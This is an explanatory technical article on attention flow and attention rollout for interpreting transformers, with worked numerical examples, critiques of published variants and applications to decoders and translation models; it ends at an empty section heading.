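# Attention flow: maximum flow through a transformer's attention graph

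## What problem does attention flow address?

Attention flow estimates how much information from each piece of an input text could reach a chosen point inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, together with attention rollout, which takes less computation. Both methods start from attention weights, which are numbers that a transformer computes anyway. Researchers often plot these weights to see which words a model relied on. The problem with these plots is that, from the second layer upwards, the weights no longer refer to single words.

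### Tokens, layers and attention weights

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token. Many classification models also add an artificial token, usually written CLS, whose vector in the last layer is the input to the classifier.

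Positions exchange information through attention. For each position, the layer compares that position's vector with the vectors at all positions, including its own, and converts the results into attention weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average transformed copies of the vectors. If position A "attends to" position B with a weight of 0.6, B's transformed vector counts for 0.6 of the average that A receives. For a text of n tokens, the weights form an n × n table with one row per attending position.

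A layer normally has several heads, which run this computation in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and table of weights. Abnar and Zuidema average these tables to get one table per layer, whose rows still sum to 1. "Raw attention" here means this averaged table.

The layer adds the new average to the old vector, which a bypass called the residual connection carries forward unchanged. A normalisation step then rescales the result. A small feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another.

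### What a weight in a higher layer points to

In the first layer, an attention weight on the position of "key" is a weight on the word "key". By the second layer, the vector at that position includes information from every position it attended to, so a weight on it is a weight on a mixture. Each later layer mixes these vectors further.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much information from different tokens mixes in BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google. They passed 21,723 tokens through the model and used gradients to estimate what share of each position's vector came from the token originally there. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Even so, a simple linear map from the final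 vectors back to the input recovered the right token 93% of the time. A position's final vector therefore usually still identifies its word, although most of the measured influence on it comes from other tokens. This gives some justification for labelling high-layer positions with their words, but it does not show how to divide a weight on a position among the words that contributed to it.

Abnar and Zuidema saw the problem in a small model they trained to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. The model had six layers, eight heads and vectors of 128 numbers. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because its subject is "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. Yet in the three example sentences they plotted, the raw attention of CLS above layer three was spread almost evenly across the words, so it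 gave little indication of which ones mattered.

The lower layers look different. In a blog post about attention flow, Abnar (2020) traces the "key to the cabinets" sentence through them. In layer 1, the verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3, CLS attends mostly to the verb's position. Information from "key" can therefore reach CLS in two steps, which a plot of the last layer doesn't show. Three plots from one small model cannot establish that high-layer attention is generally flat, but the argument from mixing doesn't depend on that. Even sharply peaked attention in a high layer would fall on a position that already mixes information from several tokens.

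A second reason for caution is that infinitely many different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues found that this happens when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have dimensions (64 in the BERT model they used). They proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. Abnar and Zuidema mention it as a possible substitute for raw attention in their own methods but did not test it.

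Attention flow was proposed during a dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions at all. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that the weights often correlate poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights can yield the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that weights may provide one explanation even if it isn't the only one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the networks in this dispute mostly had a single attention mechanism. Transformers therefore added a further difficulty, because they mix information from different tokens across layers.

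### The residual adjustment

To trace a high-layer weight back to the input, one has to allow for the residual connection, because each position carries its own old vector forward. Abnar and Zuidema do this with a short derivation. Let W be the raw attention of a layer and V the table of vectors entering it. Ignoring everything in the layer except attention and the residual connection, the vectors leaving it are

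V + WV = (W + I)V,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each row of W + I sums to 2. Halving restores a sum of 1 and gives the residual-adjusted attention:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Every position thus keeps half of its weight for itself and distributes the other half according to raw attention.

An invented example shows the effect. A transformer has two layers, one head and the three tokens "key", "cabinets" and CLS. In layer 1, all three positions have the same raw attention. In layer 2, only the row for CLS matters, because we want to know what reaches CLS at the top.

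| Attending position | Raw attention W on key, cabinets, CLS | Adjusted attention A on key, cabinets, CLS |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, key | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, cabinets | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

The equal split between W and I is an assumption, and measurements contradict it. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of each attention block (attention, residual connection and normalisation) into the part contributed by other positions and the part contributed by the position itself, and compared their sizes. Under the 0.5 formula, other positions should account for about 48% of the total. The measured average was 19% in BERT-base and 16% in RoBERTa-base,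 a related model. Raw attention would imply 96% or 97%, so the formula is a large improvement, but it still overstates the mixing in each layer by a factor of more than two. No single constant would fit every model, since the measured share ranged from 15% in the large version of BERT to 37% in the tiny one. Rollout and attention flow both use A, so both have this error.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices of successive layers. For a transformer with L layers,

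R = A(L) × A(L−1) × … × A(1),

where A(1) belongs to the layer nearest the input. The entry of R in row i and column j is the score of input token j for position i in the top layer.

A picture of the same calculation is useful later on. Draw a node for each token position in each layer, with the input tokens at the bottom, and draw an edge from each position to every position it attends to in the layer below. This is the attention graph. Matrix multiplication amounts to following every path from the top position down to the input token, multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results. In the example, three paths lead from CLS at the top to the input token "key":

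- through the middle position of "key": 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- through the middle position of "cabinets": 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- through the middle position of CLS: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

The rollout score of "key" is therefore 0.35. The same sum gives 0.25 for "cabinets" and 0.40 for CLS. Raw attention in layer 2 put three times as much weight on "cabinets" as on "key", but rollout scores "key" higher because much of the information at the other positions came from "key" in layer 1.

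Multiplying the weights treats them as proportions. If 0.3 of what CLS holds came from the middle position of "cabinets", and 0.3 of what that position holds came from the word "key", then 0.09 of what CLS holds came from "key" by that route. The rows of each A sum to 1, so the rows of R do too, and each score is a share of that total.

The product leaves out parts of a real transformer's computation. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the learned transformations that attention applies to the vectors before and after averaging them, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks. They treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads material between positions and do not claim that it faithfully accounts for the model's output. Repeated averaging can also make the rows of R more alike with depth, as happened in transformers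 they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. Once the rows are nearly equal, the scores hardly depend on which top-layer position is chosen. Rollout is still widely used, and Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, calls it the standard way to summarise attention across layers.

Abnar and Zuidema ran their analysis on encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, the design used for generating text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so both rollout and attention flow give early tokens extra weight. They advise correcting for this before applying either method to a decoder.

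### Attention flow

Attention flow keeps the attention graph and the adjusted weights but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that an edge can carry. The score of an input token is the maximum flow between that token and the chosen position, which is the largest amount that can pass through the network when no edge exceeds its capacity and every node in between sends on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the score as a measure of how much could be routed, rather than how much arrives. Abnar and Zuidema reported that these scores track independent measures of importance better than raw attention does, and Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued in 2021 that the scores are Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game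 theory.

### Input gradients, blank-out and rank correlation

Abnar and Zuidema compared their scores with two measures of importance that do not use attention weights as scores. One is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when the numbers representing a token change very slightly. A gradient has many components for each token, and a common way to reduce them to one score is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses this norm. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which can be quite different from the effect of losing a whole word.

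Blank-out replaces one token at a time with UNK, a stand-in for an unknown word, and records how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. If the probability of "singular" fell from 0.95 to 0.60 when UNK replaced "key", the blank-out score of "key" would be 0.35. The method can miss words that duplicate each other. If either of two words is enough for the right answer, replacing only one changes the probability little, so both get low scores.

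These measures come in different units, so the comparison uses ranks. Spearman's rank correlation orders the tokens by each measure and checks how well the two orders match. Without ties it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Rollout ranks the example tokens CLS, "key", "cabinets". If blank-out ranked them "key", CLS, "cabinets", the differences would be 1, 1 and 0, and the correlation would be 0.5. With three tokens and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so a single short sentence says little, and an average over many sentences is more informative. The coefficient also ignores the size of the scores.

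Madsen and colleagues point out that gradients and ablation scores are not themselves guaranteed to be faithful to the model, so neither a high nor a low correlation with them can prove whether an attention-based score is faithful.

### Other uses of the name

Several unrelated methods have names similar to attention flow. *Attention Flows*, by DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), presents a visual tool for tracing attention patterns through BERT and comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, by Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), presents a question-answering model. *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks*, by Plettenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2025), uses "flow attention" in networks that process graphs such as electronic circuits and power grids. In these networks, each node's attention weights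 sum to 1 over its outgoing edges, so that the network can satisfy conservation of current. This changes the model itself, whereas Abnar and Zuidema's method analyses a trained transformer without changing its computation.

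## How is attention flow computed?

Computing attention flow means building a flow network from a transformer's attention weights, then finding the largest flow that the network allows. The second step is a standard problem that researchers studied in the 1950s to work out how much a railway network could carry, and ordinary graph software can solve it.

### Flow networks

A flow network consists of nodes joined by one-way edges, each with a capacity. The flow starts at one node, the source, and ends at another, the sink. A flow assigns an amount to every edge under two rules:

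- Capacity limit: no edge carries less than zero or more than its capacity.
- Conservation: every node except the source and the sink sends on exactly as much as it receives.

The value of a flow is the total that leaves the source, which by conservation equals the total that reaches the sink. A maximum flow is a flow with the highest possible value. Several flows can reach that value by different routes.

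For a transformer, the computation runs as follows:

1. Run the transformer on a text and compute the residual-adjusted attention A of every layer.
2. Draw the attention graph. With n tokens and L layers, it has n(L + 1) nodes, including the input tokens.
3. Give each edge the matching entry of A as its capacity.
4. Choose a hidden position (any position above the input, such as CLS in the top layer) as the source, and one input token as the sink.
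5. Find the maximum flow. Its value is the token's score.
6. Repeat step 5 with each of the other input tokens as the sink.

For a 20-token sentence in a 12-layer model such as BERT-base, the network has 260 nodes and up to 4,800 edges. If the source is in the first layer, a single edge connects it to each input token, so the score is that edge's residual-adjusted weight. Rollout gives the same score there, and the two methods differ only from the second layer up.

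In Abnar and Zuidema's version, the edges point downwards, from the position that attends to the position it attends to. Information in the transformer moves the other way, and some later papers draw the edges upwards. The score is the same either way. Reversing every edge and swapping the source and the sink does not change the maximum, because the same amounts on the same edges still obey both rules. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) gives one algorithm for each direction and confirms that both reach the same maximum.

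### Finding the maximum flow

The classic algorithm, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, starts with zero flow on every edge. It looks for an augmenting path, which is a path from source to sink on which every edge has spare capacity. It then sends as much flow along that path as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats these steps until no augmenting path is left.

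A path may also cross an edge backwards if the edge already carries flow. This cancels some of that flow and reroutes it, so the algorithm can correct a poor early choice of path.

A small case shows why this matters. Suppose a transformer has two tokens and three layers, and we want the flow from position 1 at the top to input token 2. The adjusted weights are:

| Attending position | Weight on position 1 below | Weight on position 2 below |
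|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, position 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, position 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, position 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the algorithm first picks the path through position 1 in layer 2 and position 2 in layer 1. This path carries 0.5 and fills the last edge, from position 2 in layer 1 to token 2. The source can send another 0.5 to position 2 in layer 2, but the only edge from there leads to position 2 in layer 1, whose edge to token 2 is full. So the algorithm sends this 0.5 to position 2 in layer 1, then backwards to position 1 in layer 2, cancelling the 0.5 on that edge, and then down through position 1 in layer 1 to token 2. Two routes now carry 0.5 each, for a maximum flow of 1.

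The same case shows why the capacities of all paths cannot be added up. Three paths lead from the source to token 2, and each could carry 0.5 on its own, but their sum of 1.5 is more than can leave the source. Abnar and Zuidema give this as a basic difference from rollout, where adding up the paths is correct. In attention flow, paths that share an edge must share its capacity.

Some algorithms need whole-number capacities, so Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prepare a version in which they multiply all weights by a power of ten and drop the remaining decimals. They choose the power that leaves the smallest nonzero weight with one digit. For example, if the smallest weight were 0.034, they would multiply by 100 and it would become 3. This loses some precision, mostly in the small weights.

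### A three-token example

In the previous section's example with "key", "cabinets" and CLS, the attention flow scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, which is the same order that rollout gave. The two methods differ on a second invented example, which the rest of the discussion uses. It also has two layers and three tokens, and the output position is position 1 in layer 2. All weights in the table are residual-adjusted.

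| Attending position | Position 1 below | Position 2 below | Position 3 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, position 1 (output) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With only two layers, no search for augmenting paths is necessary. Each path from the output position to a given token passes through a different middle position, so the paths share no edges. Each path carries the smaller of its two capacities, and the flow is the sum:

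flow to token i = Σⱼ min(A2[s, j], A1[j, i]),

where s is the output position, j runs over the middle positions, and A1 and A2 are the adjusted matrices of layers 1 and 2.

| Input token | Through position 1 | Through position 2 | Through position 3 | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 | min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3 | min(0.1, 0.3) = 0.1 | 0.5 |
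| 3 | min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.3 | min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.1, 0.6) = 0.1 | 0.6 |

Rollout instead multiplies the two weights on each path and adds the products, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.30 for token 2. Undoing the residual adjustment of the output row gives the raw attention in layer 2.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
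| Attention rollout | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Attention flow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The three methods rank tokens 2 and 3 differently. Raw attention scores token 2 far higher, rollout scores them equally, and attention flow scores token 3 higher. Most of token 2's rollout score comes from one path, through middle position 2, whose upper edge has weight 0.3 and lower edge 0.7. Attention flow limits this path to 0.3, the capacity of its upper edge. Token 3 has two paths, through middle positions 1 and 2, whose lower edges (0.3 and 0.2) fit within the capacities of the edges above them (0.6 and 0.3). Attention flow counts these lower weights in full, whereas rollout multiplies them by the upper weights.

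The flow scores add up to 1.9 because each comes from a separate computation on an empty network. For instance, the edge from the output position to middle position 1 carries 0.6 in the computation for token 1, 0.1 for token 2 and 0.3 for token 3. No single flow could carry all three amounts at once. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of anything came from token 1. Dividing the scores by their total gives 0.42, 0.26 and 0.32, which preserves their order but doesn't make them shares of one flow.

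### Separate and joint flows

Papers use the name "attention flow" for at least three constructions. Abnar and Zuidema's original, the separate flow, computes the maximum flow between one hidden position and one input token, and repeats the computation for each input token.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) uses a joint flow. It runs the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph, with the edges pointing upwards, and scores each token by the amount that flows out of it. In the running example, the edges at the output position have a total capacity of 1, so the three scores share a total of 1. No token can score higher than it does when its flow is computed separately, because any flow it sends in the joint version could also be sent on its own. The rollout scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are one valid way to divide the flow, but there are others,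 which is also a problem for the Shapley argument.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also compute a joint flow, but from all top-layer positions at once. They add a super-source with an edge to every position in the top layer, and a super-sink with an edge from every input token. These edges have a capacity equal to the number of tokens, which is high enough never to limit the flow. The scores then describe the top layer as a whole rather than a single position such as CLS.

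To apply this to the example, suppose the layer-2 rows for the other two positions are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The top layer can now send out 3 in total, 1 from each position. Middle positions 1 and 2 could each receive 1.1 but can pass on only 1, so the maximum joint flow is 2.8. In this version, a middle position that many others attend to can therefore become a bottleneck, even if those others are unrelated to the output of interest.

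Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also leave the residual term out of their capacities, so a position keeps only the weight it gives itself through attention. They propose two variants that replace each attention weight with either the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, or the weight multiplied by that gradient. Both variants set negative values to zero before averaging over heads. Their reported results for "attention flow" come from their own joint version with plain attention weights, so those results do not directly test the 2020 method.

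In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) returned to separate flows. They defined the network formally because they found its construction unclear in earlier papers. Their version for encoders can take one output position or a group, and for a classifier they used only the CLS position. They also extended the method to single heads and to transformers that generate text.

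### Single heads

Averaging the heads hides differences between them. One head may attend to the previous word while another links verbs to their subjects, and a user may want a score for each. Keeping only one head's weights in every layer and computing the flow through them is a poor way to get that score, because heads don't form separate channels through the network. Each attention step ends by combining the outputs of all heads into a single vector, which the feed-forward network then mixes further. Every head in the next layer takes the result as input.

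Abnar and Zuidema therefore treat one head separately only in the layer of interest and average the heads in all layers below. For rollout, they multiply the chosen head's matrix by the ordinary rollout of the lower layers. For attention flow, they take the capacities of the top edges from the chosen head and the rest from the averaged matrices. They describe summing the lower heads in their appendix, but average them in the main text. Summing eight heads without rescaling would make each row add up to 8.

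Suppose the output row of the running example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is the average of two heads with adjusted rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first head gives flow scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and the second gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The second head ranks token 3 last, although the averaged network ranks it second. The two heads' scores average 0.7, 0.5 and 0.55, while the averaged network gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. With rollout, the average of the head scores would equal the averaged network's scores. With attention flow, spare capacity in one head can make up for a low-capacity edge in another when the heads are averaged, so the averaged network's score is at least as high as the average of the head scores.

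Metzger and colleagues warn about mixing but also follow a single head number through all layers, arguing that heads tend in practice to keep their tasks. This is hard to justify in general, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Renumbering the heads in one layer, along with their parameters, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes the flow for "head 3". Keeping one head in the top layer and averaging the heads in the other layers avoids this problem.

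In one of their examples, a translation model turned "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German with "Der Pilot", the masculine form. One head's flow concentrated on "pilot lost her" in the English and "Der Pilot" in the German, while another's concentrated on "pilot" and "suitcase", with little on "her". Metzger and colleagues concluded that the first head was the place to look for the cause of the gendered translation. The flows are a reasonable lead, but confirming that the head is responsible would require changing or removing it and checking whether the translation changes.

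### Why decoders favour early tokens

The bias towards early tokens in decoders comes from the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. The first position can attend only to itself, while every later position can attend to the first. More paths through the attention graph therefore lead to early tokens than to late ones, regardless of the text.

A three-token decoder with perfectly even attention makes the effect visible. Each position divides its raw attention equally among the positions it can see. After residual adjustment, the three rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and about (0.17, 0.17, 0.67), and every layer has the same weights. The scores for the last position are:

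| Number of layers | Rollout for tokens 1, 2, 3 | Separate flow for tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 |

After 12 layers, rollout gives 94% of the total to the first token, even though no position gives it more attention than other tokens. In each layer, some of the weight moves towards the start of the text, and none can move back. Attention flow also comes to favour the first token, but far less strongly, because flow scores can't exceed 1 and the last token keeps a direct path of capacity 0.67 regardless of the number of layers.

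Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general result of this kind for the product of attention matrices, which is rollout without the residual term. They considered a network made only of causal attention layers, with bounded parameters and no positional encoding (the component that tells a transformer where each token stands). As the number of layers grows, the share of the first token tends to 1 for every position. The share of any later token j after t layers is at most

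C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks faster for tokens further from the start. The proof depends on the fact that softmax, the function that produces attention weights, never sets a visible position's weight to exactly zero. Giving every position half of its own weight back, as the residual adjustment does, slows the drift to the first token but doesn't stop it.

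Wu and colleagues found that other masks change how fast the weight drifts or where it collects. If each position can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the weight drifts towards the first token more slowly. If all positions can see a prefix of K tokens, the weight collects on those K tokens together. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract the drift, but only partly in the experiments.

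The structure of the mask is one reason for high scores at the start. Another is that trained language models learn to put much of their attention on the first token, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) discusses. This is usually called an attention sink, which is unrelated to the sink of a flow network. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that heads attend to the first token when attending elsewhere would not be useful, which limits how much the layers mix information. Another is that the first token's vector encodes global information that affects the output. Attention flow gives the first token too much credit under the first explanation, because the wide edges to it carry little of importance, but some of that credit is deserved under the second.

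Measurements of what decoders use for their predictions don't show such dominance by the first token. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window across texts so that the same words appeared at every position. They then used gradients to estimate how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. If position made no difference, the last two words would receive 20% of the total. They received about 30–40% in the early layers and almost everything in the final layer. The first two words received more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and less in Phi-2.

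The early layers are the fairer comparison with rollout and attention flow, because each vector there still mostly represents its own word. The final-layer result follows largely from the architecture, since a decoder predicts the next token from the last position's vector alone. But even in the early layers, recent words mattered most, and the first words had a modest advantage. Most of these tests used ten-word windows, so they are weaker evidence about long texts.

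### Networks for decoders

Metzger and colleagues build the decoder's network with edges that run upward from a token's position only to the same or a later position in the next layer. The capacities are attention weights averaged over heads. The flow ends at the last position in the top layer, because the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position. Explaining a whole generated passage requires repeating the computation for every new token, each time with a longer network.

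To remove the effect of position, they also require that every input token get the score c when every edge has capacity c. Uncorrected flow doesn't meet this condition. Suppose there are k positions from the input token to the output position, counting both ends. With two or more layers, k routes connect the two without sharing an edge, one through each of those positions, so the flow is k × c. With ten tokens and the output at the tenth, the first token would score 10c and the last c.

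Dividing each score by k would satisfy the condition. The formula that Metzger and colleagues print is different. For input token m, predicted token n and N tokens in total, they divide by

1 + (N − (n − m)) − m.

The two m terms cancel and leave N − n + 1, which is the same for every input token. Dividing by it rescales all the scores for one prediction equally, so the balance between early and late tokens doesn't change. If their software follows the printed formula, their results still contain the positional effect that the correction was supposed to remove.

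Dividing by k would not be right for real attention weights either, because each row's weights sum to 1 and the residual adjustment gives each position a large weight on itself. In the three-token decoder with even attention, the deep-network flows were 1.00, 0.83 and 0.67. Dividing them by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, so the last token has twice the score of the first even though attention was even. A closer correction would divide each token's score by the score that even attention gives the same position in a network of the same length and depth.

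Metzger and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 with the prompt "My name is John, my profession is". When the model predicted "doctor", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession", which is plausible, but the first token still tended to receive the most flow. They saw the same bias, regardless of input, in DialoGPT, a 24-layer dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggested that focusing on the first token might suit Reddit, where many comments are very short.

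This explanation cannot apply to GPT-2, which showed the same pattern but was not trained on Reddit conversations. The causal mask and attention sinks would produce a high first-token score in both models. A high score for a decoder's first token is therefore weak evidence that the token mattered, unless the score is also high compared with first-token scores in other texts.

### Encoder-decoder models

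Many translation systems have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each decoder layer attends to the decoder's own earlier positions and, through a second set of weights, to the encoder's output. Metzger and colleagues join the two networks with edges from the top of the encoder to the positions in every decoder layer, using the second set of weights as capacities. Flow from a source word can therefore enter the decoder at several depths before reaching the position that predicts the next word.

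Joining the networks changes the scale of the scores. Without rescaling, a decoder position receives edges with a total capacity of 1 from the decoder and another 1 from the encoder. Scores for source words can then exceed 1, which cannot happen with the residual-adjusted weights of an encoder alone.

Metzger and colleagues tested the joined network on a small transformer trained to find values that make a logical formula true. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets is always false, so the answer depends only on b. The flow to the tokens in brackets was much lower than the flow to b, even when the brackets came first. This test is useful because the irrelevant part is known in advance, but they showed the result for only two versions of one formula.

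Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, had already used attention flow to study why transformers translating between English and Chinese sometimes left out a negation and so reversed the meaning. In one case, a Chinese word for "unhappily" became "fortunately". To find out whether information about the negation had failed to reach the decoder, they computed the flow from decoder positions to the source word that expressed the negation. They kept the highest value for each word and compared the values for negations the model had translated with those for negations it had dropped.

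| Direction and decoder layer | Flow, translated correctly | Flow, dropped |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, layer 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| English to Chinese, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| English to Chinese, layer 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Chinese to English, layer 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chinese to English, layer 4 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Chinese to English, layer 6 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Attention flow could not identify which negations the model would drop. From English to Chinese, the dropped negations had slightly higher flow than the translated ones. From Chinese to English, the translated negations had higher flow in two of the three layers, as expected, but the rank correlation between flow and outcome never exceeded 0.15 in size. Raw attention was no more useful in practice, with correlations of at most 0.23.

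Tang and colleagues concluded from the high values that most of the information about the negations had reached the decoder, so the error must arise later. They pointed to the training data, where about 17% of the Chinese-English sentence pairs had a negation word on only one side. These mismatches may well contribute to the error, but the flow values alone don't show that the information arrived. Flow measures the capacity of the routes from the negation word to the decoder, and a high-capacity route may carry little information that the model uses.

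## What does a large maximum flow say about a token?

A large maximum flow means that the attention graph has high capacity between a token and the chosen position. It does not measure how much of the token's information arrives there. In deep networks, the score can also depend almost entirely on the first layer, so many tokens can tie.

### Limits and proportions

Rollout treats a weight as the proportion passed on, while attention flow treats it as an upper limit, so their results diverge quickly with depth. On a path of twelve edges that each have weight 0.5, rollout gives about 0.0002, while attention flow lets the path carry 0.5, as much as a single edge.

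The flow score also describes a best case, because the algorithm chooses routes that give priority to the scored token at every position. A position in a transformer holds a mixture of information from which later layers cannot separate out one token's contribution, whereas a node in the flow network can send everything it receives towards one input token. This is why the path through middle position 2 in the running example gave token 2 the full 0.3 and not rollout's 0.21.

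Abnar and Zuidema preferred the looser reading, though they accepted that rollout is stricter and produces more focused scores. Because the attention graph is already a rough approximation of the model, they saw no reason to expect exact proportions to be more accurate, and in their tests the looser rule seemed to help. Their argument has some merit, because multiplication compounds errors. If every weight on a twelve-edge path is 10% too high, rollout's product is about 3.1 times its correct value, while the path's limit is only 10% too high. Flow can therefore be less sensitive to errors in the weights, but it may still measure the wrong quantity.

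Abnar and Zuidema also noticed that attention flow spreads its score over a set of heavily attended tokens without separating them sharply. One of their test sentences began "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun and the missing verb should agree with "article". Attention rollout and attention flow both gave fairly high scores to "article" and to the distracting plural "systems". Abnar and Zuidema thought rollout's sharper contrasts made sense for another sentence, which the model got wrong, but less so for this one. On this view, attention flow produces a shortlist of tokens that may matter, and small differences within it mean little.

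Their other evidence for the looser reading came from two sentences in which BERT had to fill in a missing pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", only attention flow's scores for the two names matched BERT's preference between "his" and "her". In the other sentence, rollout's scores did too. Two sentences are too few to show which method is better.

### The minimum-cut bound

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the source to the sink, and its capacity is the sum of the capacities of those edges. The max-flow min-cut theorem states that

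maximum flow = smallest capacity of any cut.

The first half of the proof is that no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because all flow has to cross every cut. The second half uses the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which runs until no augmenting path is left. At that point, consider the set of all nodes that the source can still reach through spare capacity. Every edge that leaves this set is full and no flow comes back in, so the flow equals the capacity of the cut around the set. *I-CARE* (2026), a paper about unlearning in text-to-image models, gives this proof in an appendix and interprets capacities as strengths of influence. Under this interpretation, the maximum flow is the least total strength that someone would have to remove to isolate the sink from the source.

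Likewise, a token's attention flow score is the smallest total attention weight whose removal would disconnect it from the output position. Token 2 in the running example scores 0.5, the total weight of the three edges that must be removed to cut it off: the output position's edges to middle positions 2 and 3 (0.3 and 0.1) and the edge from middle position 1 to token 2 (0.1). A high score means that disconnecting the token requires removing a lot of attention weight, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the connection.

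Two cuts exist in every encoder's attention graph. One consists of all edges that leave the source. Their capacities sum to 1, because each row of A sums to 1. The other consists of all layer-1 edges into the input token. Neither cut can have a smaller capacity than the maximum flow, so

flow to token i ≤ min(1, Σⱼ A1[j, i]),

where A1 is the residual-adjusted attention of layer 1 and j runs over all positions. The bound holds for any number of layers.

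Let cᵢ be the total raw attention that token i receives from all positions in layer 1. The residual adjustment halves this total and adds 0.5 for the token's own position, so the adjusted weights sum to 0.5 + 0.5cᵢ. Each of the n positions distributes raw attention of 1, so cᵢ averages 1 across the tokens. The bound is therefore 1 for every token that receives at least average attention in layer 1, and between 0.5 and 1 for the others.

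### Saturation with depth

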